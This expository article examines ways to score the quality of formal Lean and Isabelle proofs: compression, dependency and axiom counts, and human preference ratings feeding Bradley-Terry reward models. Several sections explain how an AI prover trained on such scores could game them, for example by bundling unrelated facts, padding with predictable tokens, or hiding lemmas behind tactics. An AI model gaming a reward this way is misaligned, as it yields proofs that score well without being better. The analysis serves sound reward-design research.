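| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, bits per token | 5.15 | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Unused assumptions | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
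| Share of possible compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |

The energy gap between human research code and Mathlib is more than four fifths as large as the gap between OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib. Human research proofs are as long as OpenAI's and leave as many assumptions unused. But OpenAI's proofs have many more intermediate claims and achieve much less of the possible compression. The human sample is small, though. The proof-term figures come from 11 compiled projects from the two research efforts, and the energy figure adds two more efforts.

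Energy mainly measures conformity to Mathlib. Names account for 76% of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib, although renaming a lemma doesn't change the argument. The clearest evidence comes from the human research projects. The parts written for later inclusion in Mathlib score 5.15 bits per token, exactly the same as Mathlib itself, while the parts that people on the same projects wrote for a different audience score differently.

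Aryal also compared the kinds of step in the proof terms, ignoring names, and OpenAI's proofs still differed from Mathlib's. OpenAI's projects were 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random samples of Mathlib are from the rest, and 3.7 times as far when each call to automation counted as one step. For human research code, the corresponding figures were 1.8 and 1.1. Changes in Mathlib can affect this measure too. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with `lia`, which does the same job, and treating the two as different would have increased OpenAI's distance by 13%.

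### How to game a compression score

Counting the library closes some of the obvious loopholes and leaves others open.

| Way to improve the score | Does a full two-part count prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Moving an argument into a lemma with one use | Yes |
| Moving an argument into another file | Yes, if the count covers every new file |
| Bundling unrelated facts | No |
| Imitating the house style | No |

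*Proof-Refactor* warns that rewarding the number of new lemmas would encourage "fake modularity", such as wrappers around existing results, helpers that nothing uses, and helpers so large that they contain most of the proof. All three add to the description length unless several proofs share them. The paper measures length by counting the words in the whole file, including any helpers in it, and its rewritten files were still 4.5% shorter on one benchmark and 6.5% shorter on another.

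Description length also penalises good lemmas. About 4,000 of the theorems in Metamath's library are used only once, and a program that minimised description length would fold most of them back into the proofs that use them. Some of these theorems state a fact worth knowing, and others may become useful in more proofs later. Description length is calculated only from the proofs already in the collection, so it doesn't include a lemma's value to future proofs.

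Hiding an argument in another file makes a proof look shorter only if the trainer leaves that file out of the length count. In practice, a trainer will leave out Mathlib and count everything new. An author could then get a lemma accepted into Mathlib and cite it without its proof being counted, but a human reviewer would have to approve the lemma first.

Bundling unrelated facts into one lemma is harder to stop. Suppose ten proofs each need the same three facts, and each fact has a 15-token statement and a 40-token proof. As separate lemmas with 3-token citations, they take 3 × 55 + 10 × 9 = 255 tokens. If joining them into one lemma that states all three takes 6 extra tokens, and a tactic can use the whole bundle after one citation, the total is 165 + 6 + 30 = 201. The bundle is 54 tokens shorter, but it has no subject, and nobody would think to look for it. A proof that uses only one of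 the facts might need no extra tokens, because the token counter of Gu and colleagues treats `facts.2.1` as a single token.

Energy also has a loophole. Because it is an average, adding predictable tokens can lower it. If a proof has ten tokens at 7 bits each, adding ten at 2 bits each raises the total from 70 bits to 90 but lowers the average from 7 to 4.5. Something similar happened when Aryal trained a similar model on the steps of Mathlib's proof terms. Over all theorems, OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's both averaged 3.27 bits per step. Among proofs without unnecessary claims, OpenAI's averaged 3.37 and Mathlib's 3.13. The unnecessary claims were predictable enough to improve OpenAI's overall average. Scoring the total number of bits would fix this.

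A two-part count wouldn't stop a prover from imitating Mathlib's names and habits, because the model of Mathlib takes the place of the library in that count and its size is the same for every proof. Imitation has some value, since people who know Mathlib can find and read familiar code more easily. But a reward for low energy would also penalize a proof with a new idea, because nothing in the library looks like it.

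## Using the fewest lemmas and axioms

A score can also count the lemmas and axioms a proof relies on. A proof that uses three lemmas may look more elegant than one that uses thirty, and a theorem that needs fewer assumptions applies more widely. Lean records what each proof uses, so a program can compute these counts without human ratings.

### What to count and why

Write D(p) for the set of lemmas, definitions and axioms that a proof p names. Most of these have dependencies of their own, so the full set beneath the proof is

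$$D^*(p) = D(p) \cup \bigcup_{d \in D(p)} D^*(d).$$

An axiom has no proof, so the search stops there. Five counts are in use or easy to compute:

| Measure | What it counts | Main reason to keep it low |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lemmas | Lemmas in D(p) | Fewer library changes can break the proof |
| All dependencies | Everything in D*(p) | People can see what the theorem rests on |
| Axioms | Axioms in D*(p) | The theorem holds under weaker assumptions about mathematics |
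| Imports | Files that Lean must load first | The file compiles without most of the library |
| Assumptions used | The theorem's own hypotheses that the proof needs | The theorem is more general |

Suppose each lemma has a 1% chance of changing in a new release, independently of the others. A proof that directly cites 33 lemmas then has a 28% chance of needing repair, and one that cites 8 has a chance of about 8%. The lemmas used to prove those cited lemmas don't affect this risk, because a proof keeps working as long as the statements of the lemmas it cites stay the same. They do matter to someone who wants to know whether a theorem indirectly depends on a disputed axiom.

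Imports are the crudest of the five. Every proof in a file shares the same imports, and the single line `import Mathlib` loads the whole library, so counting import lines would favor loading everything over loading only the modules a proof needs.

### Minimal and minimum sets

A set of lemmas is minimal if the proof fails when you drop any one of them. It is a minimum if no smaller set works. Suppose the goal is a ≤ d and the library has five relevant facts. In this graph, an arrow from x to y stands for the fact x ≤ y:

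```text
a → b → d
a → c → e → d
```

Either route proves the goal. The upper route uses a minimal set of two facts, and the lower route uses a minimal set of three. Neither set contains the other, but only the upper one is a minimum.

A program that starts with all five facts and drops them one at a time can end with either set. If it drops a ≤ b first, the lower route still proves the goal, so it then drops b ≤ d and finishes with three facts, none of which it can drop. A search guaranteed to find the smallest set may have to try every subset. With 20 facts, that means over a million subsets, while dropping facts one at a time takes 20 attempts.

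The smaller set of direct dependencies isn't necessarily better either. If the proof of b ≤ d uses 50 other lemmas and the remaining four facts are axioms, the upper route has two direct dependencies and 52 in total. The lower route has three direct dependencies and no others.

### How Sledgehammer drops unneeded lemmas

The proof assistant Isabelle has a tool called Sledgehammer that searches for proofs and then tries to shorten the list of lemmas they use. It works roughly as follows:

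1. A filter picks the library facts that look most relevant to the goal, often several hundred.
2. Sledgehammer translates the goal and these facts into a simpler logic and passes them to several outside provers.
3. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer notes which facts it used and runs it again on subsets of them until it has a minimal set.
4. Sledgehammer tries various Isabelle proof methods on the remaining facts and suggests the fastest one that works.

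*Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) gives an example in which the filter selects 512 facts. The outside prover uses three of them, and minimisation reduces these to two. Isabelle's built-in prover, `metis`, then proves the goal from those two in 23 milliseconds.

Blanchette, Desharnais and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hammering Away*, the user's guide to Sledgehammer, that outside provers often use many more facts than they need. Sledgehammer shortens the list for practical reasons, to make it easier for Isabelle to rebuild the proof and to keep clutter out of the finished file. The guide describes the result as minimal, meaning that no single fact can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. Whether a fact can be dropped also depends on the prover, because one that runs out of time without the fact might have succeeded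 with a better search.

The number of facts also depends on which proof method has to use them. One of Bartl and colleagues' examples is the theorem that x ≤ xⁱ for natural numbers x and i, with i greater than 0. An outside prover's proof led to a list of five facts for `metis`, including 1 = 0 + 1. Another method, `auto`, needs only two:

- either x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1
- if a ≥ 1 and n > 0, then a ≤ aⁿ

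A reader can easily finish the proof from there. If x is 0, both sides are 0, and otherwise the second fact applies. But `auto` succeeds only when the script also states which values to substitute into each fact. The shorter list is clearer partly because of this added detail.

That extra detail can also lengthen the list. For a theorem about midpoints in geometry, `metis` failed to find a proof from four facts within one second. With the right values filled in, it found one in 50 milliseconds, but two of the facts appeared twice with different values. A score that counted citations would rank the failed list above the one that worked.

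The number of facts a proof cites can also depend on the search tool. *Magnushammer* (2023) describes a system that chooses facts with a neural network and passes them directly to Isabelle's own methods. Its proofs typically cite more facts than Sledgehammer's because no outside prover narrows down the choice first. The longer list is therefore a poor measure of how many facts the theorem needs.

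### Reverse mathematics and purity

Sledgehammer searches for a small set of facts that is enough for one proof. In reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that Harvey Friedman started in the 1970s, researchers look for the axioms that every proof of a theorem needs. They start from a weak base system that, roughly speaking, guarantees the existence of only those sets of numbers that a program can compute. If this system can't prove a theorem, they look for an extra axiom that is enough to prove it. Then they try to prove the axiom from the theorem. If they succeed, no weaker axiom would have been enough.

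Take the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. It follows from an axiom called arithmetical comprehension, which guarantees many sets that no program can compute. For the reverse direction, let f be any function on the natural numbers that never takes the same value twice, and let

$$c_n = 2^{-f(0)} + 2^{-f(1)} + \dots + 2^{-f(n)}.$$

This sequence increases and never exceeds 2, so by the theorem it has a limit c. To check whether f ever takes the value k, you can choose n so that c − cₙ is less than 2⁻ᵏ. If f took the value k after that point, the added 2⁻ᵏ would push the sum past c, so you only have to check f(0) to f(n). The theorem therefore implies that the set of values of f exists. If this set exists for every such f, arithmetical comprehension is known to follow. For some computable f, no program can compute the set, so the base system isn't enough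 to prove the theorem.

Such a result sets a lower limit on the strength of the axioms used in any proof of the theorem, but it doesn't rank the proofs that reach that limit. A particular proof may also use much stronger axioms than necessary.

Purity of method concerns a proof's ideas rather than its logical strength. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is pure because it stays within arithmetic. The product of any finite list of primes, plus 1, has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology, the study of open and closed sets. He calls a set of integers open if it is a union of infinite arithmetic progressions, such as …, −1, 2, 5, 8, …. The multiples of each prime then form a closed set. If there were finitely many primes, all their multiples together would also form a closed set, so the remaining integers would form an open set.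 But the only remaining integers are 1 and −1, and a non-empty open set has to be infinite.

Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs that there are infinitely many primes do much the same calculation, though most mathematicians would call them very different. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, ran formal versions of both as programs that take a finite set of primes and return a prime missing from it. The two programs returned the same prime on all 1,024 sets tested. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 it was 211, their product plus 1. This agreement depends on how Furstenberg's program carries out one of the topological lemmas. Another reasonable choice makes it return 13 instead of 7 for the set containing 2 and 3. Still, the impurity of Furstenberg's proof seems to come more from the concepts it introduces than from what it computes.

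### Dependencies of 19 Lean proofs

Nikolaou also compared 19 Lean proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2, and the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers. For each proof, a program merged in any helper lemmas written for that proof alone, then recorded the Mathlib lemmas the proof term used directly, all its dependencies, and its axioms. The table shows eight of the proofs.

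| Proof | Tokens in the script | Direct lemmas | All dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes: Euclid | 211 | 33 | 5,435 |
| Primes: Euclid, in smaller steps | 348 | 38 | 3,920 |
| Primes: cites Mathlib's own version | 56 | 20 | 3,667 |
| Primes: Furstenberg | 869 | 88 | 5,842 |
| Primes: the sum of 1/p is infinite | 50 | 8 | 16,247 |
| Sum: induction, using `ring` | 32 | 37 | 3,803 |
| Sum: induction, each step by hand | 72 | 15 | 3,592 |
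| Sum: Bernoulli numbers | 93 | 108 | 15,681 |

The proof with the fewest direct lemmas has the most dependencies overall. It cites Mathlib's theorem that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, is infinite. There must then be infinitely many primes, since adding finitely many fractions gives a finite total. The script is short because almost all of the argument is in Mathlib's proof of that theorem.

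Among the prime proofs, the one that cites Mathlib's own version of the theorem has the fewest total dependencies. A score that rewards fewer direct lemmas or fewer total dependencies would therefore rank it above a proof that writes out Euclid's argument in full.

Small changes to how a proof is written also affect its lemma and dependency counts. Writing Euclid's proof in smaller steps adds five direct lemmas but removes over a quarter of the dependencies, because the new steps use a different part of Mathlib. Using `ring` to prove the sum formula cuts the script to less than half its length but more than doubles the number of direct lemmas, because the tactic automatically adds lemmas to the proof term.

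The list of a proof's dependencies can reveal things that a count does not. Nikolaou searched each list for library theorems that immediately imply the one being proved. The proof from the infinite sum depends, several layers down through a technical lemma, on Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is still valid, because Mathlib proves that theorem separately by Euclid's method, but it is no longer an independent proof. Neither the count of its direct lemmas (eight) nor the count of its dependencies (16,247) shows this.

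Nikolaou's main purpose was to measure how different two proofs are. One of his best measures is the overlap between their dependency sets X and Y, |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|, which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. He had sorted the proofs in advance by how closely they resembled a standard proof of the same theorem. The average overlap was 1.00 for rewrites of the standard proof, 0.66 for similar proofs and 0.45 for very different ones. The categories were his own judgement, and no panel of mathematicians has checked them.

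Furstenberg's proof has only 7% more dependencies than Euclid's, but their overlap is 0.70, so which lemmas a proof uses seems to matter more than how many. Overlap can also mislead. Euclid's proof has an overlap of 0.88 with a proof that uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a factor, but only 0.66 with the proof that cites Mathlib's version, which is essentially Euclid's argument.

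### Lowering the count without improving the proof

Cut elimination, which copies a lemma's proof into the script, removes the lemma from the count. If the copied proof cites no new facts and nothing else needs the lemma, both the direct count and the total fall by one. Repeating this for every lemma leaves only definitions and axioms, so the smallest possible number of lemmas is always zero, however long the proof becomes. The minimum is interesting only if something else limits the choice, such as a cap on length or Sledgehammer's fixed list of facts.

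Bundling facts into one lemma can game a dependency count, just as it can game a compression score. If a proof cites ten lemmas, its author can state all ten facts in a new lemma and cite that instead, which cuts the direct count from ten to one. Counting indirect dependencies as well reveals the bundling if the new lemma cites the old ones, because the total rises by one. But if the author moves the ten proofs into the new lemma and deletes the originals, the total falls by nine.

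The easiest way to lower the lemma count is to let a tactic choose the lemmas. Lean's `simp` simplifies a goal using a large collection of lemmas that Mathlib's contributors have marked for it, so the script doesn't have to name them. Isabelle's `simp` works similarly. In the first example in the guide by Blanchette and colleagues, the goal is to prove that if the one-item lists [a] and [b] are equal, then a = b. Four outside provers find proofs, and Sledgehammer turns each into `by simp`, which has a lemma count of zero. Lean users can instead write `simp only` with a list of lemmas, but every lemma they name adds to the count, as with `grind only`.

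Counting lemmas in the proof term, as Nikolaou did, includes the ones that `simp` finds. But it also worsens the author's score when a tactic happens to use many lemmas. Few readers would feel they had to know 37 facts to follow the short `ring` proof, whose last step is routine algebra.

An accurate list of lemmas can still leave most of the work to the reader. Bartl and colleagues show this with an ordering that has a smallest element ⊥ and a largest element ⊤. Sledgehammer reports that if ⊥ is not less than ⊤, then any two elements a and b are equal, and that this follows from two facts: nothing is greater than ⊤, and every element other than ⊥ is greater than ⊥. This works because ⊥ and ⊤ must be the same element, so nothing is greater than ⊥, and a and b must both be ⊥. That argument uses the two facts five times in total, with different elements each time, but the lemma count is two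 whether or not the script spells this out.

### The conflict with library practice

A score for using few lemmas rewards the opposite of what library maintainers generally want. If Mathlib already contains a result, a reviewer will usually ask the author to cite it, and in one case a Mathlib revision replaced a reconstructed result with a single citation. Proving an intermediate fact in a `have` step always scores better than stating it as a separate lemma, but reviewers prefer the lemma if the fact might be useful elsewhere, because other proofs can't use a claim inside a proof.

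AI-written libraries already tend to do this. *Lean Census* counted `have` steps and the similar tactic `suffices` in Mathlib and six other libraries. It classes a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of them. The table also shows how much of each library's text is in lemmas and other declarations that the rest of the library uses exactly once, and how many declarations are private, meaning other files can't use them.

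| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib, computer science | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib, physics | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
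| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

All four AI-written libraries have more inline claims than any of the human-written ones. CSLib and CSLib Frontier offer the closest to a fair comparison because they cover the same subject, and the AI-written library has five times as many. In Atlas, theorems that other declarations use have more inline claims on average (3.47) than the rest (2.17), so the extra claims aren't confined to final results that nobody was going to reuse.

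The evidence on reuse is more mixed. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti have about as much single-use text as the human-written libraries, and only CSLib Frontier and Atlas differ noticeably. The count covers only reuse within each library, so it doesn't show how often the AI-written proofs cite Mathlib or rebuild something Mathlib already has.

A library's purpose may explain part of the difference in inline claims. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs and counterexamples, which people write and review. It has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. An author who expects nobody to build on a proof has little reason to turn each step into a lemma. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose doesn't explain why so many declarations in the AI-written libraries are private.

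### Counting axioms or assumptions instead

The number of axioms hardly varies between proofs in practice. Counting them seems to avoid the conflict, because an author can cite any number of lemmas without adding an axiom, but all 19 of Nikolaou's proofs use the same three, even the proof by induction of the sum formula. One makes equivalent statements equal, one makes related objects equal when Lean groups them together, and the third, the axiom of choice, picks an element from any non-empty type. Mathlib's tactics and basic lemmas use them throughout. If every attempt at a theorem scores three, a trainer can't use the score to tell the attempts apart.

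An author who wants a lower count has to avoid those tactics and lemmas, which often means reproving library results without the axiom of choice. That can be worthwhile if the proof is also meant to be a method of calculation, but otherwise it again conflicts with library practice. The number of axioms is also a poor guide to their strength, since a single axiom can combine three others or assert something far stronger. A trainer would do better to fix a list of permitted axioms and reject any proof that uses any others.

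Counting the theorem's own assumptions works better. Nikolaou states the theorem about primes as the claim that no set has all three of these properties:

- it is finite
- every member is prime
- every prime is a member

Euclid's proof, which has the lower count, never uses the second property. It therefore proves the stronger result that no finite set of positive whole numbers contains every prime, whatever else the set contains. Furstenberg's proof, as Nikolaou wrote it, needs the second property to rule out 1 as a member, since every integer is a multiple of 1.

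If a proof doesn't use an assumption, the theorem doesn't need it. Aryal found such unused assumptions somewhat more often in OpenAI's proofs than in Mathlib's. A theorem may not need every assumption its proof uses, though, because another proof may do without some of them. To show that a theorem needs an assumption, you have to find a counterexample that satisfies all the other assumptions. The set of all primes shows that the theorem needs the first property, and the set containing only 2 shows that it needs the third.

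This count rarely discourages authors from citing the library, and does so only when a library lemma requires an assumption that a direct argument could avoid. The best remedy then is to generalise the lemma, which helps everyone who cites it. But the count is too coarse to rank most proofs. All four scripts for `swap` use both halves of the single assumption `h`, so the padded script gets the same score as the other three.

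## Ratings by mathematicians

Anyone who reads Lean would still rank the padded script for `swap` last of the four. People can judge qualities that nobody has turned into a formula, so a trainer could ask mathematicians which proofs they prefer and reward those. This works only if mathematicians agree to some extent and if a proof can't get a higher rating without being better.

### Scores, comparisons and decisions

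Researchers collect judgements in three main ways:

- A reader scores one proof at a time, for example from 0 to 5. This takes only one reading per score, but readers differ in what they mean by a 4.
- A reader sees two proofs and picks the better one. This takes two readings and doesn't show whether either proof is any good.
- Someone makes a decision for their own reasons, such as merging a proof into a library or accepting an answer on a website. Such decisions exist in huge numbers, but a reviewer may turn down a fine proof because the library already has the theorem.

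Scores cause trouble when readers have different standards. Suppose three readers score three proofs of the same theorem out of ten:

| Reader | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All three readers prefer A to B and B to C. But if the generous reader scores only C and the strict reader scores only A, then C gets 7 and A gets 4, so C wrongly ranks above A. A pairwise preference avoids this problem because one reader judges both proofs by the same standard.

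### Turning preferences into a reward

The usual way to combine pairwise preferences is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each proof i a score βᵢ, and the probability that a reader prefers proof i to proof j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

Suppose 15 readers compare each pair among three proofs, A, B and C. A beats B by 10 votes to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. If C has a score of 0, then B's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, and A's is ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula gives A a probability of 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 of beating B and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5 of beating C, which matches the votes exactly. Real votes rarely fit this well, so a program finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely.

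Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves every probability the same. This isn't a problem in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for each theorem anyway. But if readers only compare proofs of the same theorem, their votes can't be used to tell whether a proof of one theorem is better than a proof of another.

People can't compare every attempt in a training run. A group of 32 attempts contains 496 pairs, which would take one reader about 41 hours at five minutes a pair. Trainers therefore use a sample of human preferences to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a proof y and predicts its score r(y). For each pair in the sample, training reduces the loss

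$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other}))}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred proof one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred proof's score relative to the other's. The trained network can then score millions of proofs that nobody has read.

Bradley–Terry scores can also hide disagreement. If half the readers always prefer a terse proof and the other half always prefer an explained one, the two proofs get equal scores, just as they would if no reader cared. A reward based on these scores would serve neither group, so it matters whether mathematicians have similar tastes.

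### Disagreement about a celebrated proof

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein tested this with a proof that should have been popular. It was a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof pairs each line through at least two of the points with each given point off that line. Choose the pair, P and ℓ, with the smallest distance between them, and let Q be the point on ℓ nearest to P. If ℓ contained three of the given points, two of them would lie on the same side of Q (or one would be Q itself). Draw the line through P and whichever of those two is farther from Q. The other is closer to this line than P is to ℓ, which contradicts the choice of P and ℓ. So ℓ contains exactly two of the points.

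The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection by Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler inspired by Paul Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the perfect proofs. Aigner and Ziegler call this one "simply the best". The study's 112 participants were 47 PhD students, 12 postdocs, 52 faculty members and one person who didn't give a position. They rated on a five-point scale how accurately each of 20 adjectives described the proof.

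Four of the adjectives ("ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking") made up an aesthetic score from 4 to 20. This score was below the midpoint of 12 for 60.4% of the participants and above it for 31.5%. The study also scored the other three dimensions from Inglis and Aberdein's earlier survey, which were intricacy, precision and utility, and sorted the participants into three groups:

| Participants | Aesthetics | Intricacy | Precision | Utility |
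|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | high | low | high | high |
| 25 | low | low | low | high |
| 36 | very low | low | low | low |

Neither research area nor career stage clearly predicted how a participant rated the proof. Some of the disagreement may come from strict and generous readers using the scale differently, but not all of it can, because the first two groups both found the proof useful yet disagreed about its aesthetics and precision.

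The study's adjectives may also have made the proof look worse than it is. They didn't include "elegant" or "beautiful", and a reader could easily find a ten-line argument elegant without calling it profound. Because the study used only one proof, it couldn't show whether people who scored it differently would still agree that it is better than another proof.

### Agreement about rankings

In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (2023), Sa, Alcock and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. Participants saw two equations at a time, each with a short description, and chose the more beautiful one. In a second study, mathematicians compared proofs, most from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. The researchers then split each group of participants in two at random, calculated Bradley–Terry scores for each part, and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed. They repeated this 1,000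 times.

| Participants | Compared | Judgements | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 British mathematicians | 20 equations | 480 | 0.72 |
| 24 Chinese mathematicians | 20 equations | 480 | 0.72 |
| 81 British undergraduates | 20 equations | 1,620 | 0.70 |
| 31 British mathematicians | 8 proofs | 248 | 0.64 |

The groups also agreed with each other. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked highest among the proofs.

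Sa and colleagues suggest that mathematicians have similar preferences but different standards for a high score, like the three readers in the earlier example. That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* measured how much individuals vary, while the correlations in the table compare groups. If you split the 112 participants at random, the two halves would probably give the proof almost the same average score, even if people within each half disagreed widely.

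Individuals often disagree even when group rankings are stable. The British mathematicians ranked the rule that the derivative of eˣ is eˣ fifth, with a score of 0.665, and the triangle inequality tenth, with −0.046. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a British mathematician would choose the rule about eˣ over the inequality 67% of the time. The Chinese mathematicians' scores for the two were −0.598 and 0.366, so a Chinese mathematician would choose the rule 28% of the time. Each group had 24 people, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

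If 67% of readers prefer one of two proofs, a trainer who asks one reader gets the minority view a third of the time. Taking a majority vote of nine readers reduces this to about 14%.

One person's taste isn't completely stable. In an older experiment that Sa and colleagues describe, 15 mathematicians rated the beauty of 60 equations twice, two to three weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. This may be partly because the second round allowed only three answers: ugly, neutral or beautiful.

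Participants tended to prefer shorter equations. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's expected score by 0.89, enough to cut its chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal equation from 50% to 29%. The effect was smaller for the undergraduates and wasn't statistically significant for the Chinese mathematicians. This is some support for using length as a proxy, but only for equations, because a longer proof may be easier to follow, while a long equation is hard to take in at a glance.

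The proofs in the second study weren't all of the same theorem, so readers may have preferred some of them because they liked the theorems. Training needs comparisons of proofs of the same theorem. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, collected such comparisons from 38 mathematicians, who judged how well several proofs of one proposition explained it. The mathematicians' judgments showed an "extremely high level of agreement". One proposition is little evidence, and explaining well isn't the same as being elegant, but these judgments are closer to what a reward needs than a ranking of famous equations.

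### Agreement without expertise

In 2019, the psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger took a less direct approach, asking people to rate how similar mathematical arguments were to paintings and to pieces of classical music. Mathematicians, mathematics undergraduates and people without such training all agreed more often than chance would predict, which suggests that beauty in mathematics is not purely a matter of private taste.

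Other participants rated the arguments and artworks on qualities such as elegance and intricacy. Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art* reports four proofs and nine qualities, and TherapyToronto's *Study looks at how people gauge the beauty of math* reports a sample of 300 people. Johnson told Scientific American that he was most surprised that these ratings could predict which paintings the first group had matched with which arguments. Inglis, who was not involved in the study, found the results "quite counterintuitive, albeit very persuasive" because his own work had led him to expect unstable judgements.

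Doing better than chance is a low standard, and four arguments are a very small sample. Agreement among raters also doesn't show that they understand a proof, since they may all be responding to a surface feature, such as how complicated the proof looks.

### Comparing machine-made proofs of Euclid

The studies so far used proofs and equations that people had written and polished. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare Lean proofs from two sources. Their system, Pistis, is designed to produce faithful proofs, which follow a written proof step by step. It gives each sentence of Euclid's *Elements* its own formal claim, and a language model then proves the claims in order.

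Proposition 6 of Book I shows why this is difficult. It says that if the angles at B and C in a triangle ABC are equal, so are the sides AB and AC. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and marks a point D on it so that DB equals AC. The triangles DBC and ACB then have two pairs of equal sides, with equal angles between them, so they are congruent. But DBC is only part of ACB, so they can't be congruent.

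A Lean script can instead lay the triangle on its own mirror image and conclude at once that the two sides are equal. This proof is valid and would score higher under a length reward. It is unfaithful because it uses none of Euclid's argument, although many mathematicians would find it more elegant than his.

For the human study, the team randomly chose 30 of the 48 propositions in Book I and compared Pistis's proofs with those in LeanEuclid, an earlier formalisation. The reviewers were 14 formal-methods researchers and students who knew Lean and geometry and were independent of the team. For each proposition, they saw Euclid's text and the two Lean proofs in random order, without comments or other identifying marks, and could use Lean to see what each line established. Each reviewer received 10 propositions, and together they completed 127 of the 140 reviews.

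Reviewers first scored each proof for fidelity:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Lean proof doesn't represent the textbook's argument |
| 1 | Only isolated facts from the textbook appear |
| 2 | Some essential steps appear, but important parts are missing or hidden |
| 3 | The main route is recognisable, with notable omissions, compression or unclear automation |
| 4 | The essential steps are there, with minor formal differences |
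| 5 | The proof closely follows the textbook's route and is readable |

Pistis averaged 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. Reviewers then compared the two proofs on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

| Question | Preferred Pistis |
|---|---|
| Which proof makes the argument clearer and easier to follow? | 63.0% |
| Which proof better represents the textbook's proof? | 73.2% |
| Which proof do you prefer overall? | 62.2% |

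Overall, reviewers favoured Pistis 2.89 times as often as LeanEuclid. If you ignore ties, that corresponds to a difference of about 1.06 in Bradley–Terry scores.

The 11-point drop between the last two questions suggests that some reviewers thought Pistis followed Euclid better but didn't prefer its proof. They therefore distinguished fidelity from quality, even though their task was to compare the proofs with Euclid's. The blinding was also imperfect, because Pistis gives each sentence its own step. A reviewer could learn to recognise its proofs after a few examples without knowing which system had produced them.

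The study still supports stating intermediate claims explicitly, which a length reward discourages. Pistis proofs include claims that LeanEuclid leaves to automation, and most reviewers found them easier to follow. The extra claims didn't slow checking either. Lean compiled all 48 of Pistis's Book I proofs in 13.3 minutes. LeanEuclid's took more than seven hours, and seven of them didn't compile within the one-hour limit per proposition.

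### The part of preference that criteria miss

In a doctoral thesis, Sa found that people generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about why. If mathematicians could say exactly what they liked, a trainer could use a list of criteria instead of a reward model.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference such criteria leave out. They gathered decisions that people had already made about 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, and trained three kinds of model to predict them:

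- one uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a formula is correct
- one also uses written criteria that a language model applies, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument"
- a full model learns directly from the texts and the decisions, with the criteria scores as extra information.

They measured each model by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the stated criteria miss is

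$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For example, if the full model had an AUC of 0.70 and the criteria reached 0.66, the gap would be 1 − 0.16/0.20, or 20%.

In mathematics, the gap ranged from 8% to 26% depending on the task. Written criteria could therefore capture most of what the full model could predict, but programs could check much less of it. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, correctness checks had an AUC of at most 0.55 for predicting which answer the asker would accept, while written criteria reached about 0.65.

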